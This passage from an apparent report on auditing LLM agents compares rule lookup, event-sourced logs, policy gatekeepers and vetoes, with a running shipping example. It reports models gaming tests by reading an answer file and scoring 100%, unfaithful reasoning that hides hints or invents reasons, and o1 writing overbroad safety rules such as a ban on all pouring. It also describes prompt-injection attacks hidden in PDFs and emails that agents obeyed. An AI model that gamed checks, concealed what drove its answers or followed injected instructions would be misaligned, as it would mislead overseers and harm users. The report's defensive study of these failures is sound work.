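Suppose a robot fails to grip glass cups three times with a force of 15 newtons and succeeds twelve times with 25. A program groups the events by skill, object and environment, counts the successes and stores a recommendation to use 25 newtons. The stored entry includes the number of observations, a confidence value, the version of the program and a pointer to the last supporting event. The robot's planning software can read these entries but not change them.

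In the tests, the program produced the same entry from 1,000 events when the researchers shuffled them, and running it again changed nothing. The result therefore doesn't depend on which process finishes first, whereas in PRECEPT's parallel training it did.

A simulation also tested whether such entries help a planner. The entries reduced failed attempts from about 498 to 110 in 1,000 decisions, mostly because the robot stopped trying to pick up an object that it could grip only 20% of the time. Successful grips also fell, from about 503 to 435. The robot did not become better at gripping, but having fewer failures may justify having fewer successful grips if failures break glass.

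Success rates based on counts adjust slowly when conditions change. If Hamburg has accepted 200 bookings and then closes permanently, its success rate is still 95% after ten failures, and it takes more than 200 failures to fall below half. The system cannot give recent events more weight. If it counted only the last 20 bookings, the rate would fall below half after 11 failures, but the company would have less evidence for each rule. PRECEPT, by contrast, can replace a rule after a single failure.

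Both systems also rely on their records being accurate, so anyone who can insert false events or edit the table can change what the agent does. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* suggests cryptographic signatures for events, which would show where each record came from but not whether the event was reported truthfully.

### Approving rules before they take effect

An agent that learns from failure replaces an outdated rule only after the rule fails, and these failures add to the ones caused by new keys. Suppose a company has 1,000 rules for hazardous goods and half of them become wrong each year, the upper end of DEC's estimate. With four ports to choose from, each outdated rule fails once, and the agent then picks one more wrong port on average before it finds the right one. That makes 1,000 failed bookings a year, or ten accidents if one failed booking in 100 leads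 to an accident, as assumed earlier.

A success can also teach the agent an unsafe rule. A port may accept a container that it isn't equipped to handle, and the mistake may go unnoticed until there is a fire. PRECEPT would store that booking as a rule with full confidence. The list of permitted ports should therefore come from licences and safety data, as it would for a shield.

An agent can also propose rules for a person to approve. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Google Cloud and demonstrates it on invoice processing. A specialist explains in ordinary language what the agent did wrong, and a language model drafts a correction rule. A program then checks that the rule has the right format, applies to the case in question and doesn't accidentally affect other cases. If it does affect other cases, the model narrows the rule, up to three times.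 The rule takes effect only after the specialist approves it.

The check on other cases uses a sample, so it can miss rare side effects. If a rule wrongly affects 1% of cases, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them 61% of the time, and a sample of 300 will miss them 5% of the time. The program also can't check whether the correction itself is right. Omran and colleagues write that their checks guarantee "rule correctness", but the checks establish only where a rule applies. They don't report how often approved rules turned out to be wrong.

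The system makes mistakes easier to undo. It saves a copy of the whole rule base before every change, records who approved each rule and for which cases, and lets staff disable a rule without deleting it. Specialists can approve individual corrections, but changes to the underlying business rules need several people's consent. The system does not yet track how well each rule performs or flag rules that nobody has reviewed for a long time. With as many changes as XCON had, reviewers would face about ten decisions a day, and some would probably start approving rules without reading them closely.

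Approval also takes time, and a port can close overnight. The company could let the program disable a rule immediately after a failure but require approval for any new one. Orders with that key would then go to an employee until somebody approved a replacement. This is safe only if no harm comes from taking no action in the meantime. A freight order can usually wait until morning, but disabling a rule that shuts a valve at high pressure could allow the accident that the rule was meant to prevent.

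If the company releases approved changes together as a numbered version of the table, the same key leads to the same action for as long as that version is in use. Continuous learning does not guarantee this. Engineers can also check each version for conflicts and forbidden actions before releasing it.

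## What an audit record can establish

Suppose an agent sends a container of hazardous goods to Ningbo, which isn't equipped to handle it, and the shipping company asks an auditor to find out why. By then the agent may have replaced the rule it used, or the provider may have updated the model, so the auditor has to rely mostly on what the company recorded when the agent made the decision.

### Five questions for an auditor

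The auditor wants to know what happened, what caused it, whether the agent would treat a similar order the same way, whether the company's rules permitted the booking, and whether the booking was the right one. For a decision made by rule lookup, a complete record contains the order, its condition key, the rule and its version, and the path that led to the rule. For a model's decision, a complete record contains the order, the full prompt, the model's version and settings, and the response.

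| Question | Record of a looked-up decision | Record of a model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Answers it | Answers it |
| What caused it? | Names the rule | Contains everything the model received, but not which part mattered |
| Would a like case get the same result? | Yes, if it has the same key and the table is unchanged | Only repeated runs can give an estimate |
| Was it permitted? | An inspector can check the rule once for all orders that use it | An inspector or a program has to check every booking |
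| Was it right? | Needs evidence from outside the record | Needs evidence from outside the record |

The table and the model differ most on the third question. If the company has kept the old version of the table, the auditor can look up any order in it, including one that no customer ever placed. With a model, the auditor has to run the order repeatedly. If all 20 runs return Hamburg, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent chooses another port less than 14% of the time. That result applies only to that exact prompt, and the auditor can run the test only while the old model is still available.

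### Rule identifiers and stated reasons

A rule identifier names the cause of a booking because the program reads the port from the row with the matching key. That row is the only one whose contents affect the booking, which an auditor can confirm by reading the code or testing it. The identifier doesn't show why the row contains Hamburg or how the order got its key, so the company has to record those steps as well.

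A language model can also generate a reason for its decision, but that text may not match the computation that produced the decision. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what drove the output. One way to test faithfulness is to plant a known influence and check whether the explanation mentions it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The test used multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the final answer for keywords related to the hint.

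| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A company that logged only the answers would therefore miss the hint in about two thirds of these cases. The share of cases with keywords only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. These figures are approximate, because a keyword such as "pattern" can appear for unrelated reasons, and some wrong answers may have matched the hint by coincidence. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some types of hint in models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

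Asking the model for an explanation afterwards is even less reliable. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted an instruction into the model's reasoning to leave out an obvious choice, in this case Einstein. The share of lists with the obvious choice fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the type of reason given. They then asked the models why it was missing.

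| Model | Gave the planted reason when it was plausible | Gave it when it was hatred of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

In the other cases, the models usually invented a reason, such as covering a range of scientific fields. The researchers apparently asked the question in every run, including those in which Einstein was still on the list, so the rates among lists that changed may be higher. The inserted sentence clearly affected the answers, which is also a good reason to record the original reasoning. But the developers of closed models often don't release that reasoning, so Hao and colleagues left such models out.

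A second model's explanation of an agent's action is no more reliable than the agent's own if the second model simply rationalises what it sees. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three models explained 20 demonstrably wrong actions by an agent. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified 16 of them, and Gemini justified 19. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and newer models may be more critical.

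Stated reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to solve the task, according to two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A model that has to add up the costs of several routes may depend on its written intermediate results. Choosing one of four ports takes much less reasoning, so the experiments with hints are probably the better guide for the shipping agent.

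A model may write down the right rule and still not follow it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and write their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, the rule and the decision on separate lines. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7% to break even. It restated the rule, which required a raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than five percentage points, but then decided to call on the grounds that its hand was weak.

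Contradictions like this accounted for about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could analyse and 8% of the DeepSeek-Reasoner errors. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut Haiku's rate from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Both models almost always carried out the decision they had stated, with mismatches in 0.7% and 1.4% of cases.

Wang's format is useful for audits because a program can compare the separate lines and find such contradictions. When Wang instead tried to extract Haiku's decision from its free text, the apparent mismatch rate rose to 26.4%, mostly because the program picked out options the model had considered and rejected.

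An auditor can also test a stated reason. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor the model cited as decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes too. If the agent's stated reason for choosing Ningbo was express delivery, the auditor can resubmit the order repeatedly with standard delivery. If the agent still chooses Ningbo nearly every time, the explanation was probably wrong.

### Replaying recorded responses

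The best argument against needing deterministic decisions is that a company can record every response the model gives. An auditor can then replay the run exactly, even if the model would answer differently today. Auditors already review human decisions in much the same way, without expecting a clerk to decide the same case the same way again.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents ActiveGraph, an agent framework built on this idea. It uses *event sourcing*, in which a program stores every change as an event in a log and calculates the current state from the log, as a bank can calculate a balance from a list of transactions. Each event records its identifier, its type, its time, the component that produced it and the earlier event, if any, that caused it. The framework adds events to the log but never changes or deletes them.

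When the agent calls a model, the framework computes a hash of the entire request and stores the response under that hash. A replay runs the agent's code again but takes each response from the log instead of calling the model. In strict mode, it also compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. This exposes code that depends on something outside the log, such as the computer's clock.

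Nakajima demonstrates the framework by having an agent research three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a reader can trace every claim in the final memos to the call that produced it. Repeated runs gave identical logs, but the demonstration used prerecorded responses from the start, so this is no evidence of how much the model's output varies.

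Such a log is as good as a rule store's record for reconstructing a past decision, and it covers far more of what the agent did. However, it can't be used to predict the next decision, because a new order leads to a new request with no recorded response, and the model has to generate one. Nakajima acknowledges this limit, writing that the guarantee is "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible".

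The company could reuse the recorded response whenever an identical request arrived. The records would then serve as an exact-lookup table with the whole prompt as its key. Decisions on repeated requests would be predictable, but identical prompts are so rare that the table would almost never apply.

ActiveGraph can also *fork* a run by copying it up to a chosen event and continuing with something changed. If an auditor changes a setting at step 150 of 200, the program reads all earlier responses from the log and makes new model calls only from that point on. An auditor could use this to remove one of the notes about Ningbo and see which port the agent chooses.

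A single fork is weak evidence if the decision is stochastic. Suppose the original run chose Ningbo, but the agent chooses Hamburg 40% of the time with or without that note. If the fork happens to produce Hamburg, the auditor might wrongly attribute the change to the note. To measure the note's effect, the auditor needs many forks with it and many without it. Even with 100 of each, the standard error of the difference in Hamburg rates is about seven percentage points.

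A successful replay also doesn't prove that the log is authentic. Someone who changed a response and all the events that followed from it could produce a false log that replays without error. A replay doesn't undo the effects of the original run either, such as a ship booking made by a tool.

### What agreement between runs can hide

Companies can also test an agent by running the same cases several times and comparing the results. The October 2026 version of *Replayable Financial Agents* analyses 2,957 runs on synthetic financial tasks, across 12 configurations of models and tasks. In one task, the agent had to decide what to do with faulty data records. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

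One of these cases was a trade with a negative price. The agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but it called the tool that refers a case to a person only in the first. Someone comparing only the decisions would see agreement and miss this difference, which could matter a great deal to the bank.

An agent can also agree perfectly across runs without looking anything up. Granite 3.3, a text-only baseline, gave the same decision and tool sequence in all eight runs of each of the 50 compliance alerts. It never called a tool, so it decided without checking a sanctions list or a customer's profile. Some of the recorded decisions may not have come from the model, because the program entered "investigate" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in a model's text. These entries look the same as real decisions in the logs.

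The study's logs had other faults that would mislead an auditor. They recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the program never sent that setting to the provider. For cases where the decision changed between runs, the program rewrote the logs and replaced the tool results with empty lists. A company should record the settings it sent and never overwrite a log entry.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a follow-up by the same author, compared runs in more detail. Two newer models each completed 100 cases three times. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case.

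| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools and their order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, order, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, this measure can't fall below 33%, so the values in the last row are fairly close to the minimum. Many of the differences are harmless, such as a differently worded reason for referring a case to a person, but others changed the evidence. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5's search terms for earlier fixes varied slightly between runs. One run found nothing and the other two found an entry covering 50 earlier cases, though all three reached the same decision.

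Consistency is also a poor guide to whether a decision was permitted. Khatchadourian built 108 situations from explicit banking rules and asked two models, three times per situation, whether to allow, block or review a proposed action. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash wrote its verdict as text in a fixed format, while Jev could only choose from a list.

| | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between repeated verdicts | 93.1% | 98.7% |
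| Verdicts that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with the same wrong verdict every time | 9 of 101 | 46 of 105 |

Jev, the more consistent model, was wrong much more often. It never allowed a forbidden action, but it allowed 36 of 108 requests that lacked necessary evidence and blocked 40 of 107 that the rules permitted.

In a separate test, Jev judged requests under a referral offer that had expired. It approved 18 of 20 when the prompt included the requesting agent's written reasoning, and 1 of 20 when it didn't. Removing the reasoning also made the prompt shorter, so the reasoning's content may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, an auditor who finds "approved" in a record needs to know whether a fixed rule or a model made the decision and, if a model did, what its prompt contained.

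### Missing entries

All of these comparisons depend on complete records. Khatchadourian tested this by deleting tool calls from the records of 48 runs. Agreement between repetitions was still 100%, because the same calls were missing from each one. A check for required tools exposed the deletion in only 24 runs, because the calls deleted from the other 24 were to optional tools. Comparing the records with a list kept by the program that executed the calls exposed all 48. However, the list and the records came from the same process, so a fault that affected both would have gone unnoticed.

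*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that ordinary program code write the audit log entries, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In the paper's design, the code adds an entry whenever information moves, for example from a web page into the prompt or from the prompt into memory. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so if an entry is changed later, it no longer matches the hash in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so an outside party should also keep a copy of the latest one.

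The researchers tested the design on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a fault. An auditing program searched for the step where each fault began.

| Record | Faulty runs in which the program found the right step |
|---|---|
| Standard trace of model and tool activity | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full record | 98.3% |
| Full record without links between pieces of information | 48.3% |

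The researchers chose both the faults and the fields, so the full record would probably do worse on faults they had not anticipated. The loss of 50 percentage points without the links is still informative, because an auditor explaining a booking has to follow information from the order to the key and from the key to the rule. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since an entry averages 524 bytes and a thousand entries take up about half a megabyte.

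### An adjudicator with a provable log

Some systems are designed to guarantee that every decision is logged. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes one called Agentic Redux. Its agents can consult language models and propose actions, but only a deterministic adjudicator can change the system's state. The adjudicator computes the state that would follow from an action and checks it against a list of *invariants*, conditions that must always hold. It commits the change if all of them hold, and otherwise rejects the proposal or passes it to a person.

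Sterling illustrates the need for this with two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount is within the budget, but if the agents act independently, they spend $105,000. The adjudicator handles proposals one at a time, so it would approve the first and reject the second.

Sterling defines the system in the typed lambda calculus, a formal language for reasoning about programs, and proves two main theorems.

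- **Invariant preservation:** If the initial state satisfies every invariant, so does every later state, whatever the models propose and in whatever order.
- **Audit log integrity:** Every adjudication adds exactly one entry to the log. No other step adds an entry, and no step changes an existing one.

The proof of the first theorem uses induction. Only an approval can change the state, and the adjudicator approves an action only after checking that the resulting state is acceptable. So if the state was acceptable before a step, it is still acceptable afterwards. Sterling notes that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, but this argument is short enough to check by hand.

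The theorems assume that the software behaves as the calculus specifies. As with proofs about a Cedar policy, they don't show that the rules are the right ones or that the recorded facts are true. An extended version lets a person override the invariants. The first guarantee then holds only if the person's changes also satisfy them. The proofs for that version also assume that all other activity stops while the person decides.

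Each log entry contains an identifier, the time, the outcome and the action. A refusal also includes a message and the first invariant that failed, so if a booking violates two rules, the auditor sees only one. An approval doesn't include the state, but the auditor can recalculate it from the initial state, the approved actions and the right version of the code.

Agentic Redux would show whether the shipping company's booking was permitted, but not why the agent chose that port. If Hamburg and Rotterdam both satisfy every invariant, the model can propose Hamburg for one order and Rotterdam for an identical one, and the adjudicator will approve both. A rule store would determine the port, and the adjudicator could then check it like any other proposal.

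### A record for the shipping order

The table shows a possible record for the hazardous-goods order, with invented values. An audit needs only the fields marked "yes", each of which is necessary to answer at least one of the five questions or to trust the answers.

| Field | Entry | Essential | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order as received | Stored copy of the customer's message and shipping documents | Yes | To check the key against the facts |
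| Condition key and sources | EXPRESS (menu), HAZMAT (documents), PORT-503 (port's data feed) | Yes | To see how the agent classified the order |
| Parser version | 2.3 | Yes | To tell whether a similar order would get the same key |
| Path | Exact match | Yes | To distinguish a rule from a fallback |
| Rule, version and action | Rule 41, version 3, Hamburg | Yes | To name the cause |
| Table version | 118 | Yes | To look up similar orders |
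| Origin of the rule | Learned from order 1187, approved by a dispatcher | No | To find out why the row contains Hamburg |
| Permission check | Port licence rule 7, version 2, passed | Yes | To show which policy applied at the time |
| Booking request and reply | Hamburg, confirmation number 2291 | Yes | To establish what the agent actually did |
| Time and hash of the previous entry | 4 December 2026, 09:14, hash 7f3a… | Yes | To detect later changes |
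| Delivery result, in a later linked entry | Unloaded without incident | Yes | To judge whether the decision was right |
| Model's explanation | None | No | To suggest causes for the auditor to test |

The record must include the rule's version and action because PRECEPT overwrites and deletes rows. When Shahmansoori's agent falls back on the model, the record must instead include the full prompt, the model version, the settings sent and the complete response.

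With such a record, the auditor can explain what happened to the container in Ningbo. The stored order mentions lithium batteries, but version 2.3 of the parser left HAZMAT out of the key, so the agent applied rule 12, which is meant for ordinary goods. The permission check passed because it used the same incomplete key.

The auditor can then search for every other order that mentions lithium batteries but has no HAZMAT in its key, and the company can stop those containers before they arrive.

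## Dividing decisions between the model and fixed rules

A corrected parser would have kept the lithium batteries away from Ningbo, but no parser or table covers every order. The shipping company therefore has to divide the work between the language model and fixed rules. There are four common ways to do this.

| Arrangement | Path of an order | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first | The program looks for a matching rule and asks the model only if it finds none | The rule if there is one, otherwise the model |
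| Gatekeeper | The model proposes a booking, and a rule engine permits it, blocks it or passes it to a person | The model picks the port, and the engine decides whether the booking may go ahead |
| Code written in advance | The model writes a program and people review it, after which the program handles every order | The program |
| Veto | The model judges a proposal, and a mechanical check can reject what the model has approved | Both have to approve |

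### Rules first

PRECEPT works this way, with a fallback path for orders that match no row. The company can say in advance what will happen to an order only if it matches a row.

The orders left for the model are mostly unusual, so its average accuracy across all orders is a poor guide to how well it will handle them. In the earlier example of a mature table, the model was right for 70% of the unmatched orders, and combined accuracy was 96.1%. If the same model had been right for 95% of all orders, someone relying on that average would have expected a combined accuracy of 98.6%.

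A matching rule also prevents the model from processing information that isn't in the lookup key. If a customer writes in the comment field that the recipient's import licence for Hamburg has lapsed, the model might detect the problem, but the program books Hamburg without calling the model.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) apply the same order of precedence to permissions. Their system first checks each tool call against fixed rules. If these neither allow nor forbid the call, the system applies a policy that a language model has written for the current task, and blocks any call the policy doesn't mention. They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails, web pages or other data the agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

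In this test, the fixed rules covered only harmless tools for reading information, which they allowed. GPT-4o wrote the policies for everything else, so the result mainly shows how well a model can write policies where no fixed rule applies. On another benchmark, ASB, the system had no fixed rules, and the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced it to zero.

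### A gatekeeper between the model and its tools

A gatekeeper lets the model choose an action but checks each proposed action before it is carried out. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a commercial version. A gateway outside the agent's code intercepts each tool request and checks it against policies written in Cedar, which engineers can analyse before deployment. Staff can also write policies in ordinary English, which the service converts to Cedar.

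AWS promises deterministic enforcement for every action that goes through the gateway. If the shipping agent can also reach a port's booking system directly, the promise doesn't cover that route. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the gateway can now use the results of filters for harmful or sensitive content. The gateway would still apply its rule consistently, but a filter can misjudge a text.

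Some rules depend on where the agent got its information, which a single request does not show. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, present a system called PCAS, later renamed FORGE, that records every message, tool call and result in a graph. Each event has links to the earlier events it may depend on. One of their rules can be written as

Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*).

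The engine blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. For example, a customer's PDF might contain a hidden instruction to email the company's price list to a competitor. The agent reads the PDF, opens the price list and tries to send it. The engine traces the email back to both documents and blocks it, then returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

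Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no forbidden action will take place if every relevant action passes through the engine and the recorded events and links are accurate. The second condition is harder to meet when a rule depends on the meaning of a conversation. In their airline test, the engine had to establish why a customer wanted to cancel before it could apply the cancellation rule.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses simpler rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid on anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Other possible responses are asking the user, carrying out a different action or having the model reconsider.

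The table shows results without and with enforcement.

| Test | Attacks or violations | Ordinary tasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, emails and secret files | 5 of 5 runs → 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 in both | 5.3 seconds → 7.6 to 11.1 |
| FORGE, drug-safety research | 40 unauthorised database accesses in 15 runs → 0 | 15 of 15 in both | About 20% longer |
| FORGE, AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | About 6% longer |
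| AgentSpec, household robot | Up to 78.6% of tasks, depending on the hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% | A few milliseconds per check |

The violation counts are zero partly by definition. FORGE counts an action as a violation if it breaks the formal rules, and the engine blocks exactly those actions. A mistake in the rules would not show up in this count. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from the benchmark's descriptions of hazards, so hazards it doesn't describe could still get through.

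In the best-known PCAS result, compliance in customer service rose from 48% to 93%. These are pass rates on six tasks chosen because they tempt agents to break the rules. With enforcement, agents failed six of 90 runs, but none of those six involved a violation. In the later version, Palumbo and colleagues used all 164 airline and retail tasks and kept the written policy in every agent's prompt. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. These smaller gains are a better guide for a company whose orders are mostly routine. The median time per task rose by less than 7% and the average cost by less than 4%.

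A rule engine can also raise a decision to a stricter level instead of blocking it. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, had two small models decide how much scrutiny each of 166 new employees needed. The levels have an order, with mandatory human approval ranking above enhanced checks, and the program carries out

max(level chosen by the model, minimum level in the policy).

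On its own, Qwen2.5 detected elevated risk but sent none of the 43 sensitive profiles to a person. With the minimum in place, it sent all 43, and the consistency of this decision between runs rose from 0.73 to 1.0. Llama 3.1 sent all 43 without the minimum, but it also sent profiles that did not need approval. A minimum can't prevent these unnecessary referrals because it never lowers the model's choice.

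Qwen2.5's perfect score mainly shows that the policy identified the sensitive profiles correctly, which a program could have done without a model. Pacella and colleagues limit the guarantee to this one decision, and the guarantee depends on the profiles and the policy being correct.

### Code written in advance

When a model writes a program in advance, the model's output can vary only during the writing. The finished program always makes the same decision for the same input. For example, the shipping company could have a model turn the ports' published requirements into a function that returns a port, then ask a port official to check the function.

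*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* tested the method on a prediction problem. VCBench contains 4,500 anonymised profiles of company founders, 9% of whom were successful, meaning their company was sold, went public or raised over $500 million. In each of two rounds, GPT-5.2 saw 120 profiles and wrote 30 yes-or-no rules, such as whether a founder had sold a company before. A program kept each rule that applied to between 1% and 50% of all founders if those founders had a significantly above-average success rate. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then combined the remaining rules into a prediction.

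The table compares the results. *Precision* is the share of selected founders who succeeded, and *recall* is the share of successful founders the method selected. F₀.₅ combines the two and gives more weight to precision.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules after round 1 | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Rules after round 2 | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o judging each founder | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |
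| o3 judging each founder | 43.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% |
| Leading venture capital firms | 23.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% |

The paper says that its final rules outperform GPT-4o, but this is true only of precision. The figures for round 2 also don't fit together. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall,

F₀.₅ = 1.25 · *P* · *R* / (0.25 · *P* + *R*),

which gives 29.8% instead of 25.0%. Averaging over several test groups could explain part of the difference. If precision and F₀.₅ are right, recall is only about 10.7%.

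The accuracy on new founders could be even lower, because the program selected the rules using all 4,500 profiles, including those later used to test the predictions. One of the top rules in round 2, on cybersecurity experience, applied to 0.38% of founders, which is below the study's minimum of 1%. That is about 17 people, of whom about ten had succeeded.

The savings are much clearer. Having a model apply 30 rules to 4,500 founders would take 135,000 answers, whereas writing the rules takes one call. The paper reports over 99% fewer model calls.

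The researchers used variation in the rules between groups of founders to guide the next prompt, but they used a statistical filter to choose which rules to keep. A reviewer might well object to a rule that favours graduates of the world's ten top-ranked universities. The rule applied to 11.9% of founders and was statistically useful, but an investor may not want to select people that way. The same preference would be much harder to find in GPT-4o's individual judgements.

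A reviewer would also have to look for rules that are too broad or too narrow. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write safety rules from short descriptions and examples. To prevent dangerous spills, o1 banned a robot from pouring anything, which would also stop it from watering plants. Another rule made a car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. For code agents, the rules caught 87.3% of risky programs but sometimes protected only the files named in the examples.

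Reviewers can easily spot a blanket ban on pouring, but they can easily miss an unnamed file because the code looks complete. They therefore need test cases as well as the code. The shipping company could test its port function with past orders whose outcomes it knows, plus some invented orders for rare substances.

The method also needs structured inputs. A Python rule can check whether a founder's last employer had more than 200 staff, but it can't easily determine from a job description whether the founder was good at the job.

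### A veto over the model's approval

Some qualities are hard to put into code, such as whether a damage report is clear enough for an insurer. A model can judge the report while a program checks the parts that have fixed answers. The company accepts the report only if it passes both checks, so it rejects a report without a container number even if the model finds the report clear.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, a system that divides decisions between models and fixed rules to improve the prompts of agents that review contracts and code. One model drafts a change to a prompt, a program checks the text of the change, and then a second model judges whether the change is sensible. If the program and the second model both approve, the program applies the change and reruns the tests. It undoes the change if the agent passes fewer tests than before.

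The system has five layers that do not depend on a model's judgement.

| Layer | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Sealed test environment | Agents can't find stored answers |
| Separate models without tools or lasting memory | The model that drafts a change can't apply it |
| Checks on the text of a change | The program rejects oversized changes, broken formats and instructions to read files or run commands |
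| Held-back test cases | Staff can see whether a change only helps on familiar cases |
| A test case that no honest agent can pass | A perfect score reveals cheating |

The last layer grew out of an accident in early tests, when agents found a file with the expected answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. One case wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal breach of contract. No agent would have reached that answer by reading the contract, so the perfect score revealed the cheating. In a sealed environment, the same agent scored 68.1%.

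Over about 50 rounds of changes, the layers intervened 13 times. In six of these cases, the text checks and the judging model had both approved a change that made the test results worse. One such change reduced a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests was therefore at least as important as the veto, and it was possible only because the company had cases with known answers. It also takes a lot of compute. In one run with 100 cases, the tests used about 45 million tokens, while the three models that diagnosed failures, drafted changes and judged them used about 15,000.

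The count of 13 rejections somewhat overstates how well the system worked. It includes a change that replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, but Wahi writes elsewhere that the program accepted this change and that only a human audit caught it. Two other rejections were for adding too many examples, but the drafting model's instructions allowed three while the program allowed only one.

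Wahi lists failures he has no mechanical remedy for. In one case, a contract contained an illegal 36-month term and a stray semicolon. The agent reported the illegal term, but the judging model failed the agent for not reporting the semicolon. In another, the agent correctly rejected a clause, but the judging model failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase. A veto can't help in either case, because it can only overturn approvals and these were wrong rejections.

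The excessive leniency of judging models is only partly solved. One model gave a program four points out of five for robustness even though it would run out of memory under sustained load, while a human expert gave it one. Wahi proposes fixed caps on the score for certain defects, such as a memory leak, but has not measured whether they help, and somebody would still have to detect the leak.

### The case against more rules

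Rules that block harmful actions can also block useful ones. In the AgentDojo test, FORGE prevented nearly all attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by about 21 percentage points, probably because many of these tasks require acting on text from outside, such as paying a bill that arrived by email. Under the stricter of the two policies tested, the agent completed only 33.2% of its tasks.

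Blocking unsafe actions may not lead to safe results. In the customer-service study discussed earlier, agents whose unsafe actions were mostly blocked still rarely finished a task both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues warn against relying on exact figures in this field. They give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings.

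Rules also fail in situations nobody foresaw, and how they fail depends on the default. An engine that permits whatever no rule forbids will let through a new kind of dangerous cargo, while one that blocks whatever no rule permits will keep the agent from using a newly opened port until somebody adds it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that fixed permissions suit agents badly because the right permissions depend on the task. It adds that if a model writes the permissions for each task, nothing guarantees that they are right.

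*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to Progent, that hostile text in a tool's reply could lead the model to loosen its own policy. Another option is to learn the rules from records of earlier runs. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) notes that learned rules can cover new kinds of attack but lack the guarantees of fixed ones. Palumbo and colleagues fix the policy before the agent starts and accept that it will not adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

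Some decisions depend on intentions, which a list of conditions can capture only indirectly. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob may be the user's son, who receives money regularly, or a new colleague with the same name. Their rule requires confirmation if the recipient is not a verified family member. The precaution is sensible, but it would interrupt a user who wants to pay the colleague and let through a transfer to the son that a fraudster had requested.

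A model with access to the conversation may judge such cases better than any rule, but an attacker can mislead it with a convincing story. In the email test, the hidden instruction described the transfer of secret files as part of a mandatory audit, and GPT-4.1-mini treated this as true in all five runs, despite a prompt that prohibited such transfers.

### Passing the difficult cases to a person

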